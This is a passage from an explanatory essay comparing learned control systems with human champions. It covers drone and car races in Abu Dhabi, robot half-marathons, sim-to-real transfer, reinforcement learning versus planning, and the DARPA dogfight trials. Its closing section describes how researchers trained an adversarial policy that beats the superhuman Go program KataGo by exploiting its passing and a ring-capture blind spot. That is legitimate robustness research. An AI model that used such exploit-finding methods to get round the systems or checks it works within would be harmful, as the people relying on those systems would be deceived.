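Delft trained several policies for the event and named each after its fastest time on the real track, rounded down to a whole second. The slowest, M23, completed 38 of 43 flights (88%). M17, which won the solo time trial, completed five of seven (71%). Wilson's method gives plausible ranges of 76% to 95% for M23 and 36% to 92% for M17, so these counts alone do not prove that the faster policy was less reliable. But Bahnam and colleagues report a clear trade-off between speed and robustness across their policies, and the causes of the crashes support that finding.

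Both of M17's crashes happened because acceleration exceeded the accelerometer's limit of 16 times gravity. The drone's thrust reached about seven times gravity, and vibration in hard turns added the rest. Beyond its limit the sensor gave wildly wrong readings, so the software misjudged the drone's position. Delft corrected this by comparing each reading with the acceleration that a model of the drone predicted, and using the prediction when the two differed too much. M17 completed two of four flights without this correction and three of three with it. A slower policy puts less strain on the sensor, so it needs the correction less.

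Azhari and colleagues had a simpler version of the same problem. Their drone was about 30 centimetres wide, so its centre could be at most 60 centimetres from the middle of a gate before the frame touched the side. On its best run, it strayed from its planned path by 35 centimetres on average. When the team raised the target speed from about 12 to 14 metres a second, the first lap was a second faster, but the average error grew to 46 centimetres, close enough to the limit that some errors would exceed it, and the drone crashed at the 12th gate.

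Slowing down to avoid crashes is still a poor way to beat a champion. Suppose a pilot finishes 90% of heats in about 20 seconds, crashes are independent, and a coin toss settles heats in which both sides crash. A policy that takes 17 seconds and completes 71% of its flights would win about 73% of heats. A policy that takes 23 seconds and completes 88% would win only about 9%, because it beats the pilot only when the pilot crashes. Delft flew M17 in its first heat against a human, then switched to M16, a faster policy retrained from M17.

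Simulation predicted the policies' speed well but not their crashes. When Delft ran each policy 100 times in its simulator, the average times closely matched the real ones, but almost all the policies succeeded in about 90% of the simulated runs. Some of the real crashes were caused by errors in the drone's vision, which the simulator left out, and others by loose camera cables. On one flight, interference ruined 75% of the images, and the drone flew more than 25 metres without a valid one before it hit a gate.

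### MinChan Kim's win, January 2026

The league held its second drone championship on 21 and 22 January 2026. In the final, the human world champion MinChan Kim of South Korea raced a drone from TII Racing, the team of Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, rather than MonoRace. TII had flown the fastest autonomous lap of the event, in 12.032 seconds against 12.832 for Delft, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026).

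Kim beat the drone 5–4 in a best-of-nine series. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) describes how Kim let the drone lead early, flew clean lines and waited for it to crash. In the deciding heat he attacked from the start, and the drone clipped a gate and could not continue. Both detailed accounts come from interested parties, since ITWeb carries the organisers' release and Dajani wrote for TII. But they agree on the result, and neither party gained by reporting that TII lost.

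A long series exposes unreliability that single heats may not. If a drone is faster than the pilot whenever it finishes, and the pilot almost never crashes, the drone's share of wins is its completion rate. Dajani calls the drone's crashes rare, but TII won four of the nine heats, so either the drone crashed more often than that or Kim was faster in some of the heats.

Aaesha Al Shehhi, a senior researcher on the TII team, put the difference down to recovery. Kim's drone also fell during the final, but he got it flying again, which her team's drone could not do. This is partly because of how teams build and train these systems. KAIST's software computed its whole path before the race and could not plan a new one after a large error. MonoRace's policy can steer towards the next gate from an unplanned position, but each practice flight in Delft's simulator ended at the first collision with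 a gate, so training never covered recovery from one.

Al Shehhi also mentioned lighting. At speed, a drone's camera needs a short exposure to avoid blur, but this makes the images darker. Azhari and colleagues had this problem in April 2025. Their gate detector was unreliable at first in the unfamiliar hall, and they had to collect new images on site. Human pilots also fly from video, but they cope with a change of light without retraining.

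Turbulence from other drones affects both human pilots and autonomous drones. Kim spoke of "dirty air" behind the autonomous drone, and in the last heat he kept far enough away to avoid it. Al Shehhi said an autonomous drone can fail completely when the disturbance upsets its sensors, even though TII includes disturbances in training. Autonomous drones also still had trouble flying near other drones in general. In a race between four autonomous drones in April 2025, MonoRace flew into another team's drone because it had no way of detecting its competitors. When four autonomous drones started together in January 2026, only one completed the course.

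Kim's 5–4 win shows that the fastest AI team at the event could not reliably beat a champion, but it does not prove that Kim was the better racer. With four wins in nine, the plausible range for the drone's true win rate runs from about 19% to 73%. It is also unclear how much can be learned about learned control from the final. *On Your Own*, which TII researchers published three months earlier, describes a drone that used trained networks to find the gates but a conventional controller to follow a path computed in advance. In that work, the best human lap on the track without measuring equipment was 5.04 seconds and the drone's best was 5.60. To make the comparison fair, the researchers put lead-filled copies of the drone's computer and camera on the pilots' machines. If TII still used a conventional controller in January, the drone Kim raced used trained networks to find the gates but not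 to control its flight.

For drones, the closing interval had not ended by January 2026, 43 months after Swift's races. If the only standard is the fastest run on a clear track, it could reasonably end in April 2025. Winning most races against the best pilots is a harder standard. The best autonomous teams had won seven of their 12 heats in the two championships, against four different pilots.

### Autonomous cars against Daniil Kvyat

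A2RL also races full-size cars, and its human opponent each time has been Daniil Kvyat, who drove in Formula One between 2014 and 2020 and finished on the podium three times. In April 2024 he beat an autonomous car by 10.38 seconds at Abu Dhabi's Yas Marina circuit, according to the organiser, ASPIRE (2024). That November the car crashed during its warm-up lap at Suzuka in Japan, which GPblog counts as a second win for Kvyat.

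Kvyat faced an autonomous car from the Technical University of Munich (TUM) at Yas Marina again in November 2025. His best lap took 57.57 seconds and the autonomous car's took 59.15, according to RACER's *Year 2 for the A2RL brings the wow factor to autonomous racing* (2025). Both cars were the same type, so the difference of 1.58 seconds, or 2.7%, mostly reflects the driving. TUM (2025) gives its car's lap as 59.13 seconds, which hardly changes the gap.

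Semafor's *AI race cars are catching up to human drivers* (2025) compares this 1.6-second gap with a ten-second gap the year before. But the 1.6 seconds separates two best laps, while ASPIRE gives the 2024 figure, 10.38 seconds, as the margin of a race. If that race lasted several laps, the difference per lap was smaller than ten seconds.

The layout may also have changed. The full Formula One circuit at Yas Marina is 5.28 kilometres long, so a lap of 57.57 seconds would require an average speed of 330 kilometres an hour, well above the 250 that TUM gives as the event's top speed. The 2025 laps must therefore have been on a shorter layout, and Autosport reports that the time trials at the same event used the circuit's North layout. The 2025 car was also an upgrade of the 2024 model, according to The Race's *Everything we learned from A2RL's 2025 Abu Dhabi return*. The autonomous cars clearly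 improved a lot in those 19 months, but the public results don't show by how much.

In the 2025 run, the TUM car crossed the line first, according to Khaleej Times' *Human vs AI at Yas Marina* (2025), but it had started ten seconds ahead of Kvyat. Some reports made it sound like a win for the machine. Gaining 1.58 seconds a lap, Kvyat would have needed between six and seven of the ten laps to close the gap. GPblog reports that he stayed behind the car because the run was an exhibition and he wasn't meant to overtake.

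TUM MIRMI's *Triumph in Abu Dhabi* describes the car's lap as fast enough to qualify for Formula One. The comparison makes sense only as a percentage, because neither the TUM car's lap nor Kvyat's was set in a Formula One car. Formula One normally requires drivers to lap within 107% of the fastest time in the first part of qualifying, and the TUM car's time was 102.7% of Kvyat's. A driver 2.7% slower than the fastest would usually start near the back. In the same article, team leader Simon Sagmeister says there is still a gap to "human peak performance".

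Motor283 reports that autonomous cars had beaten human benchmark laps by fractions of a second in qualifying a few weeks earlier. That would be important if a top driver set the benchmark, but the site doesn't say who did. Before the final, ASPIRE's chief executive, Stephane Timpano, told Autonomous Vehicle International only that machines were "rapidly approaching" human capabilities.

By November 2025 no autonomous car had beaten Kvyat in a race or over a single lap at these events, so the interval between matching and beating the best humans had probably not begun for full-size racing cars. Gran Turismo Sophy had beaten top drivers in a video game four years earlier. A team can't crash a real car thousands of times to find the limit of grip, and its tyres change as they heat up and wear. The autonomous car also shared the track only with Kvyat, who was not trying to pass, which was easier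 than racing him for position.

### Running robots

Humanoid robots went from much slower than the best human half-marathon runners to faster than them in one year. In April 2025, Tiangong Ultra won the humanoid robots' half-marathon in Beijing in 2 hours 40 minutes 42 seconds. In April 2026, a robot from Honor, a Chinese smartphone company, won in 50 minutes 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record of 57:20.

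| Performance | Time | Average speed (metres a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot half-marathon, April 2025 | 2:40:42 | 2.2 |
| Robot 100 metres, August 2025 | 21.50 seconds | 4.7 |
| Human half-marathon record | 57:20 | 6.1 |
| Robot half-marathon, April 2026 | 50:26 | 7.0 |
| Human 100-metre record | 9.58 seconds | 10.4 |

The winning half-marathon time fell by more than two-thirds in a year. The Honor robot's average speed over 50 minutes was 50% higher than the winning sprint speed eight months earlier.

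PBS, citing the state broadcaster CCTV, reports that the runners-up took about 51 and 53 minutes, so three robots beat the human record on the same day and one lucky run can't explain the result. The runners-up were also from Honor, so their times are good evidence for one company's design but weak evidence about humanoid robots in general. Fortune (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia places only AgiBot, Unitree and UBTech in the first tier for shipments of general-purpose robots, so the company with the fastest robots was not among the biggest sellers.

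No public race took place while robots were only about as fast as elite runners. The winning robot took nearly three times as long as the human record at one annual event and was 12% faster than the record at the next. The stage in between could have lasted up to a year, but a rough calculation suggests it was much shorter. If the winning time had fallen by the same percentage every day, robots would have taken about two weeks to get from one hour, a good time for a professional, to 57:20. Progress probably came in steps, as teams finished new motors or software, so this estimate only illustrates how briefly a fast-improving machine stays within the human range.

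### Control, motors and cooling

It is harder to work out how much of this progress came from learned control, because a running robot's speed depends on both its motors and its policy. The motors limit how fast it can swing its legs. The robot lands on one leg at a time, and for part of each stride neither foot touches the ground, so the policy has to place the next foot in time to prevent a fall and correct for bumps and turns. Stronger motors are of little use if the policy can't keep the robot upright at the speeds they allow.

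Cooling matters much more over a half-marathon than in a sprint. A motor's torque rises roughly in proportion to its current, while the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current, so 20% more torque means 44% more heat. The motor's metal can absorb much of that heat for 20 seconds, but over 50 minutes the robot must shed heat about as fast as it produces it or slow down. Better cooling therefore helps explain how a robot could hold its top speed for so long.

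Cooling can't be the whole explanation. The sprinters of August 2025 ran too briefly for heat to be their main problem, yet the fastest was much slower than the half-marathon winner of April 2026. The half-marathon robot must have had more power, longer strides, better control or some combination of these. As with Ace's upgrades, only tests that change one part at a time could separate their effects.

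The drone championship comes closer to such a test because its rules standardize the hardware. In January 2026 every team flew an identical drone and could not modify it, according to TU Wien Informatics. Timpano attributed the teams' gains since the first season "almost entirely" to software. He was promoting his own event, but the rules make his claim plausible. The half-marathon has no such restriction, so a faster time may come from any part of the robot.

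Steering is a separate skill from running. PBS reports that Honor's runners-up navigated autonomously, meaning no person steered them round the course. A remote-controlled robot may still use a learned policy to balance and run, but a person chooses where it goes, so an equally good finishing time would be evidence of a narrower ability.

### Is a human record a fair yardstick?

A running record is an excellent standard of human performance. It avoids the weakness of the Atari baseline because thousands of professionals have spent years trying to run this distance as fast as possible. Officials measure the course and the time, and nobody has to judge style. A robot that beats the record by 12% has run the distance faster than any human on record.

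Race times for robots and humans are hard to compare because their bodies differ. A motorcycle also covers 21 kilometres faster than any runner, but this is not evidence of superhuman control. The robot's time is interesting because it had to run on two legs, so the result depends on what the rules count as a humanoid robot and what help they allow it. Athletics rules limit even the thickness of a runner's soles. Without similar limits on leg length, motor power and battery changes, robots' race times would mostly reflect how much their makers spent on engineering.

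The length of a race also affects whether robots or humans have the advantage. Human runners tire, and their record speed over a half-marathon is 41% lower than over 100 metres. A robot with enough cooling and charge can stay close to its top speed for the whole race, so its advantage grows with distance. The Honor robot's average speed in April 2026 was faster than the human record for the half-marathon, but at that speed 100 metres would take 14.3 seconds, which is almost five seconds longer than the human record and a time many amateur runners could match.

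Drone and car races avoid most of this problem by giving the human and the software similar machines. Kvyat drove the same type of car as the software and was 2.7% faster, so the gap mostly reflects differences in driving. A person can't control a humanoid robot's legs in the same way, so we can't directly test whether its policy controls that body better than a human could. The half-marathon times can show when robots became faster than people over that distance, but the year between the two races is a poor measure of how quickly learned control improves.

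## Experiments on simulators and hardware: what speeds progress and what limits it

Race results rarely show how much of a machine's progress came from its policy and how much from its hardware. Experiments can separate the two by keeping the hardware fixed and changing only the training, or by testing one policy both in a simulator and on hardware. Most of the useful evidence comes from racing drones, because their developers train in simulators and have published their settings, lap times and crashes.

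### From simulator to machine

Sim-to-real transfer means taking a policy trained in a simulator and using it on a physical machine. Bahnam and colleagues describe the steps for MonoRace, the Delft drone that beat three champions in Abu Dhabi.

The team began with a physics model, a set of equations that turn four motor commands into forces and movement in steps of a hundredth of a second. Thrust, for example, rises with the square of each propeller's speed, with corrections for the drone's motion through the air. The model has 30 constants for things like thrust, drag and motor response. The team estimated most of them by fitting the equations to recordings of fast flights. For three of the constants, the team removed the propellers and threw the drone spinning through the air, so that the gyroscope readings showed how its unevenly distributed weight affected its rotation.

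Fitted constants are never exactly right, and the true values change as the battery drains and parts wear. Domain randomisation prepares the policy for this by drawing every constant at random from a range around its fitted value at the start of each simulated practice flight. For M17, the policy that won the solo time trial, most ranges extended 40% either side of the fitted value. The range for motor response extended 50%, so a motor with a fitted response time of 25 milliseconds could be given any value from 12.5 to 37.5 milliseconds. The policy doesn't receive the drawn values, so it has to learn to fly acceptably whatever they are.

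Wide ranges make a policy more robust but usually slower. If thrust may be 40% below its expected value, the policy has to take corners in a way that doesn't require full thrust. Bahnam and colleagues treated the width of the ranges as a trade-off, and narrowed the thrust range to 15% for M16, their fastest policy.

Training then works as it did for Swift, with rewards for progress and penalties for crashes. Delft's simulator treats the drone as a point, so the team shrank the simulated gates to leave room for the drone's width and for errors in its estimated position. The real openings were 1.5 metres wide, but M17 trained on 45-centimetre openings, so it learned to keep the drone's centre within 22.5 centimetres of the middle of the gate.

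Real flights reveal effects that the simulator leaves out. One early policy switched the motors almost constantly between minimum and maximum power. This did no harm in the simulator, whose equations don't include temperature, but it overheated the real motors. The team added a penalty for abrupt changes in the motor commands and retrained the policy.

Some corrections need fresh data after every accident. MonoRace's camera sat on a flexible mount, so any impact could change its angle. An error of two degrees shifts the estimated position of a gate ten metres away by about 35 centimetres. After a crash or repair, the team flew the course with one of its safer policies. Software then compared the gates in the recorded images with where they should have appeared, and adjusted the assumed camera angles to find the best overlap. In tests, this recovered the angles to within about one degree.

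### Practice per hour

Simulators speed up training mainly because they produce so much practice. The advantage over one real machine is

ratio = N × s / u

where *N* is the number of simulated machines, *s* is how fast each runs compared with real time, and *u* is the share of each hour that the real machine spends practising.

Swift's 100 simulated drones produced 100 million steps in 50 minutes, or about 33,300 a second. A real drone whose policy acts 100 times a second produces 100. If the simulated steps were the same length, the simulator collected experience 333 times as fast as a real drone that never lands (*N* = 100, *s* = 3.3). If battery changes and repairs limit the real drone to flying a third of each hour, the ratio rises to 1,000. Even flying nonstop, one drone would need almost 12 days to collect 100 million steps. The teams in Abu Dhabi had at most ten hours on the track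 in April 2025, and Swift's simulator could produce that much flying in under two minutes.

Simulated robot hands can practise in even larger numbers. Miller, McInroe and colleagues (2025) trained 4,096 of them at once in *Enhancing Tactile-based Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control*. Even at real-time speed, the hands would collect 171 days of practice in an hour, and each training run took about two hours. But the team spent about 50 hours searching for good training settings for each combination of task and method, five times as long as the five final runs together. As with the training curves of game programs, the length of the last run is a poor guide to how long the whole search took.

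A simulator can also start practice wherever it is most useful, even in the middle of a fast turn, where nobody can place a real drone. Early in training, most simulated drones crash soon after take-off, so a policy that always began at the start line would rarely reach the later gates. In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, Song and colleagues therefore started their drones hovering at points all round the track. Once the policy could pass gates reliably, they started flights at racing speed from states saved during earlier successful flights.

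These ratios count hours of practice but don't measure how useful those hours are. A system trained in a simulator with the wrong air resistance learns some wrong habits, however many copies run in parallel. Some machines also don't need a simulator because practising on real hardware is inexpensive. CyberRunner beat the human record at its marble game after six hours on the real board, and the bowling robot trained for about as long. A simulator is most valuable when real practice is dangerous or expensive, as it is for drones, cars and aircraft.

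### What a simulator predicts

Delft's simulator predicted MonoRace's completion times well but its crash rates poorly, mainly because it left out errors in the vision system. In training, the policy received the drone's exact position and speed, but on the real drone it received only an estimate from camera images and an inertial sensor.

A lap time depends on thousands of commands, so small errors in the simulated physics partly cancel out. On MonoRace's fastest run, the measured forces and motor speeds sometimes differed from the model's by more than 30%, yet the policy flew the course at about the speed the simulator had predicted. However, a single bad position estimate near a gate may be enough to cause a crash.

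The crash counts are weak evidence of a mismatch between simulation and reality. M23, the most reliable policy, completed almost the same share of its real and simulated flights. M17 completed five of its seven real flights, but a policy with a true completion rate of 90% would do that badly about 15% of the time. The cause of M17's two crashes is stronger evidence. An overloaded accelerometer led to both, and the simulator in which M17 trained did not include an accelerometer.

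If a simulator can't predict crashes, developers have to measure reliability on the real machine. This takes longer than improving simulated lap times, which a team can do overnight. To show with 95% confidence that a drone crashes on fewer than 5% of its flights, a team needs 59 flights in a row without a crash, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048. M23 made 43 flights and failed on five. The slow pace of real-world testing helps explain why autonomous drones matched champions for speed before they could reliably finish a race. The 2026 champion beat an autonomous drone that failed to finish.

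### Reinforcement learning against planning

The speed of a learned policy might come from a better learning algorithm, practice on many varied drones, or a better definition of the task. To find out which, Song and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with two methods from optimal control, an older approach in which engineers write a model of the machine and a computer calculates the best commands from it.

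The first method, trajectory tracking, takes hours to compute the fastest possible flight in advance, with a set position for the drone at each moment. During the flight, a controller plans a short way ahead many times a second and picks commands that keep the drone close to that schedule. The second, contouring control, also follows a path prepared in advance but doesn't fix the timing. It aims to move the drone as far along the path as possible without letting it stray.

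The learned policy had no path. Its reward at each step was

reward = previous distance to the gate − new distance to the gate − 0.01 × rotation rate

with a penalty of 10 for a collision and a bonus of 10 for finishing. At 30 metres a second and 100 steps a second, a drone flying straight at a gate gets 0.3 metres closer with each step. If it is also rotating at 5 radians a second, it loses 0.05, which leaves a reward of 0.25.

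All three methods used the same simple model of the drone. The researchers tested them in simulation from 50 random starting positions with a 40-millisecond delay, and then on a real drone. The simulations used both the simple model, with varied thrust and drag, and a more realistic model that none of the methods had used before. Each table cell gives the average lap time and the share of successful flights.

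| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | No lap, 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | No lap, 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The learned policy was the slowest in the simple simulator but the fastest everywhere else. Trajectory tracking failed because the fastest possible flight uses full motor power throughout, so when the real drone falls slightly behind schedule, the controller has no spare power to catch up. The error then grows until the drone crashes.

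The researchers ran two further experiments to find the cause. In the first, they gave reinforcement learning the same goal as trajectory tracking, which was to stay close to the precomputed flight. It did this less accurately than the conventional controller, and both did worse in the realistic simulator. Reinforcement learning was therefore not the better optimiser. In the second experiment, they trained two policies with the same algorithm and without domain randomisation. In the realistic simulator, the policy trained to follow the precomputed flight failed, while the one trained to make progress towards the gates passed every gate.

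Song and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning did better because it could pursue a better objective. A policy that has to follow a schedule loses reward whenever it leaves the schedule, even if its new position is safe and fast, while a policy rewarded for progress can carry on from wherever it is. The second experiment supports this well because it changed the objective and kept the algorithm the same. Domain randomisation may have added to the advantage in the main comparison, but it can't account for the gap between the two policies in the second experiment.

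The planning methods would compare better with the learned policy if they used more cautious settings. In earlier work, trajectory tracking with limited thrust completed every flight, at 6.12 seconds a lap. An expert had also tuned contouring control by hand at the track until it flew reliably at 5.8 seconds a lap. The learned policy was 13% and 8% faster than these but failed on 15% of its flights. It needed no tuning at the track, which can speed development because a new policy takes minutes to train and an expert's time is scarce.

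*Race to Recovery* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, extends the conclusion to cars. It describes reinforcement learning as the strongest demonstrated approach to driving at the limit of grip, ahead of both conventional controllers and expert humans. Its first example is a policy for the video game Gran Turismo that, much like the drone, was rewarded directly for progress along the track. This example supports the explanation well, but the comparison with human drivers was made in a simulator. As of November 2025, no autonomous car had beaten Daniil Kvyat on a real circuit.

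### Do faster reactions count as skill?

Machines also react faster than people, and researchers running a controlled comparison have to decide how to handle the difference. Sony's table tennis robot Ace has a delay of about 20 milliseconds, while an elite player's is slightly more than 200 milliseconds. A ball moving at 20 metres a second travels 0.4 metres in 20 milliseconds and 4 metres in 200 milliseconds.

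A fast ball can cross the 2.74-metre table before a player who waits to see it leave the opponent's racket starts to move. Good players therefore start earlier, by reading the opponent's swing. Ace can watch most of the ball's flight and still correct its stroke. If spin makes the ball kick sideways at one metre a second when it bounces, the ball is two centimetres off its expected line after 20 milliseconds, still well within the width of a racket. After 200 milliseconds it is 20 centimetres off, and a player who hadn't predicted the kick would miss.

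Prediction can make up for some of the delay in machines too. In simulated tests of MonoRace's software, each camera image arrived 17 milliseconds late, during which a drone at top speed travels almost half a metre. The software's typical position error was 29 centimetres when it treated late images as current, and 10 centimetres when it calculated how far the drone had moved since each image.

Whether a robot's fast reactions should count as skill depends on the claim being made. They can reasonably be counted when the claim is that the robot beats a champion at table tennis, since spectators admire fast reactions in athletes and a short delay in a robot takes years of engineering. But no amount of practice could bring a person's delay down to 20 milliseconds, so a win that depends on such a short delay may be weak evidence that the policy chooses better shots. To show that its policy has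 learned to play better than the champion, the robot should also win with a human-length delay.

Developers could test how much a policy's advantage depends on quick reactions by delaying each sensor reading by an extra 200 milliseconds and retraining the policy. OpenAI Five reacted in about 217 milliseconds and still beat the world champions at Dota 2, so quick reactions can't be the main reason for that win. Song and colleagues acknowledge that lower latency helped their policy against the human pilots, but their races don't show how much.

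Faster reactions also help only up to a point. Cutting the delay from 200 to 20 milliseconds lets the system react 3.6 metres earlier in the ball's flight, but eliminating the remaining 20 milliseconds would gain only another 0.4 metres, so later progress has to come from other improvements.

### The shortest possible time

Races against the clock have a limit that games such as Go don't. Let *T\** be the shortest time in which a given machine could possibly complete the course, *T*ₕ the best human's time on the same equipment, and *T*ₘ the time under the learned policy. No policy can beat the shortest possible time, so *T*ₘ ≥ *T\**, and therefore

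margin = (Tₕ − Tₘ) / Tₕ ≤ (Tₕ − T\*) / Tₕ

If the machine's fastest possible time is 17 seconds, a policy can beat a best human time of 20 seconds by at most 15%, and one of 17.5 seconds by less than 3%.

For real machines, *T\** is hard to find. Song and colleagues computed a theoretical best lap, but they used an approximate model of the drone and warn that the real drone might not be able to fly that lap. The planned flight took about 4.9 seconds, and the learned policy averaged 5.35 seconds on the real drone. If the plan is roughly right, even a perfect policy would have cut the time by only about 8% on that track with that drone.

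A drone that is only slightly faster than a human pilot on average can win most races. Suppose the pilot averages 20 seconds and the drone 19.6, a margin of 2%, and both vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds. If the times follow a bell curve, the drone wins about 76% of races. If both standard deviations halve, it wins about 92%. The ceiling limits how far ahead a machine can finish, but a consistent machine can still be clearly superhuman by winning almost every race narrowly.

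The ceiling also affects how long a drone takes to overtake the best human. Suppose each year of work halves the gap between the drone's time and *T\**. If the human is 20% slower than *T\**, the drone takes about three and a half months to go from slightly behind the human to slightly ahead, or from 22% slower than *T\** to 18%. If the human is only 5% slower, the same change, from 7% to 3%, takes almost 15 months. If the human is within 2%, the drone never gets two percentage points ahead. The halving rate is invented, but at other rates machines should still pass people fastest where people are furthest from the physical limit.

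### When the hardware improves too

Better hardware lowers *T\** itself. A drone turning at speed *v* round a curve of radius *r* needs an acceleration of *v*²/*r*, so its top speed in the curve is √(*ar*), where *a* is its maximum acceleration. Doubling *a* raises that speed by 41% and cuts the time by 29%. It also cuts the time a drone takes to cover a fixed distance from rest by 29%. Drag and gravity change these numbers somewhat, but the effect is still large compared with the 8% that a perfect policy might have gained.

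Song and colleagues made a change of about this size when they built a drone for their races against people. It weighed 0.52 kilograms and could produce thrust of 12 times its weight, twice the highest ratio previously reported. The policy used the full thrust and completed all 15 of its test laps on one track, reaching 108 kilometres an hour and more than 12 times the acceleration of gravity. In one of its five test flights, an old battery's voltage dropped sharply and the laps were slower, but the policy kept control.

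The human pilots could fly drones identical to the policy's or similar ones of their own, so a better drone helped both sides, though perhaps not equally. A drone that flies 41% faster also travels 41% further during the pilot's reaction time, which is a much greater handicap for a person than for a computer with a shorter delay. The same upgrade for both sides could therefore let the machine pull ahead without any improvement in its policy.

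When only the machine can use hardware upgrades, as with running robots, the human's time stays the same and the largest margin by which the machine could win keeps growing.

Hardware can also prevent developers from using a faster policy they already have until they get a sensor or motor that can withstand it. MonoRace's accelerometer overloaded and its motors overheated, and both problems limited how hard the team could fly it.

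### Does physical success come later?

Learned control systems often succeed in simulation years before they succeed on a physical machine. Air combat is the clearest example. In August 2020 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs flew simulated F-16 fighters in close-range, one-on-one combat. Heron Systems' winning program then beat a human F-16 pilot in five straight dogfights, according to DARPA (2020). *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the pilot, call sign "Banger", had recently graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course.

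*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the runner-up, a Lockheed Martin program with three policies trained for different situations and a fourth that chose among them. It also beat a graduate of the same course 5–0. A pilot as good as the program would lose 5–0 only one time in 32, so both results are good evidence that the programs were better than these pilots at this simulated task.

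The task differed greatly from real combat. The simulator gave each program the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft and accepted new commands 50 times a second. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone in front of the attacker's nose, with no simulated bullets. The damage per second was (3,000 − *d*)/2,500, where *d* is the distance in feet, giving 1 at 500 feet and 0.4 at 2,000. These rules reward very precise aiming, which exact position data makes much easier.

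C4ISRNET called the conditions unrealistic for aerial combat, and The Next Web (2020) suggested that the program may have exploited a quirk of the simulator. Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commentated on the trials for DARPA, said the result applied only to "this specific scenario".

The next stage used a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. Kohler (2024) writes in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The flights started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to head-on passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart. Human safety pilots on board could switch the program off, but they never had to during the dogfights.

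The dogfights against a crewed F-16 took place in 2023, about three years after the simulated win, and testing continued in 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024). Neither DARPA nor Kohler gives a score, and the Air Force wouldn't say who won, according to the headline of The European's *US Air Force Reveals First AI vs Human Dogfight*. Breaking Defense reports that DARPA's programme manager, Ryan Hefron, said asking who won "doesn't necessarily capture the nuance" of the tests. The flights are evidence that a learned program can fly a fighter safely near another aircraft, but we can't use them to date when a program matches or beats the best humans in real air combat.

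Much of the delay came from the risk of flying real aircraft and had little to do with how well the programs could fight. Kohler notes that aviation had historically ruled out machine learning because of the risk. A program can crash thousands of simulated F-16s while it learns, but a real F-16 carries people and can't be allowed to crash even once. The Air Force may also know the results and have reasons to keep them secret.

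The gap between simulation and reality is still very wide for dexterous hands. Miller and colleagues trained a simulated hand to bounce a ball using only its joint readings and 17 touch sensors. The best version managed 88 bounces in ten seconds. They compare this with about 59 for a person, a sixth of the one-minute world record of 353 touches.

The comparison favours the simulated hand in several ways. The person kept up the pace for a full minute, with a tennis ball that weighed about twice as much as the simulated one. The simulated hand's 88 bounces in ten seconds was also the best result from several training runs, and the best method averaged 79. At 88 bounces, each one lasts 114 milliseconds, so the ball can rise only about 1.6 centimetres. Such fast tapping depends heavily on how the simulator handles contact between the ball and the hand. Miller and colleagues write that their results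 are unlikely to transfer directly to the real world, and they did not try them on hardware.

They also trained the hand to rotate two balls around each other in its palm. The best simulated version made 25 rotations in ten seconds, while the fastest person they found, in an online video, made 13. The fastest earlier robot policies, in simulation or on hardware, had made three. Dating "superhuman" hand control from the simulated result would therefore be far too early for physical robots.

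The delay can also be very short, as in drone racing. Song and colleagues trained a policy for ten minutes in a simulator and then flew it on the real drone without further training. Its average lap was less than 2% slower than in the realistic simulator, although its success rate fell from 100% to 85%. Motion capture gave the policy nearly the same information on the real drone as in training.

With that help, the policy set faster laps than all three human pilots, while Swift, which relied on its own sensors, lost ten of its 25 races against them. The comparison is rough because the drones and race formats differed, but it suggests that sensing was a bigger obstacle than control. A simulator that leaves out the sensors can make a machine look ready for the real world years before it is.

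## What happens when opponents study the system

Most people in the matches and races so far first faced the machine on the day or had about a week to practise. Go provides the best evidence on opponents who have much more time, because anyone can download a strong program and play it as often as they like.

### An adversary for KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns by self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tried to beat it with an adversarial policy, an opponent trained to exploit the weaknesses of one particular system. They estimate that KataGo is superhuman when it runs more than 128 search simulations per move, and that with 512 it is over 600 Elo points above the top-ranked human.

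The researchers trained the adversary much as KataGo's developer had trained KataGo, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own moves, not KataGo's, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A new player learns little from losing every game, so the researchers began with a weak early version of KataGo. They switched to a stronger version whenever the adversary was winning more than half its games, and later increased KataGo's search in steps to 131,072 simulations a move.

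The first adversary exploited the end of the game. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo used, hopeless stones still count unless the opponent has captured them. The adversary left a few such stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo passed as if it had won, and the adversary then passed too and won on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, but this could be dismissed as a quirk of the scoring. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and trained a second adversary.

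This adversary beat KataGo by capturing stones. It builds a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring and captures it all. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, but it usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture. With the passing rule removed and 4,096 simulations a move, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. The adversary had trained on about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's total, and used 14% as much computation.

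More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo ran a million simulations a move, and 72% of 50 games when it ran ten million. Running ten million simulations takes over an hour a move on a high-end home computer. In five positions from games KataGo had lost, it chose a losing move even after a billion simulations.

### Why a beginner can beat a champion's champion

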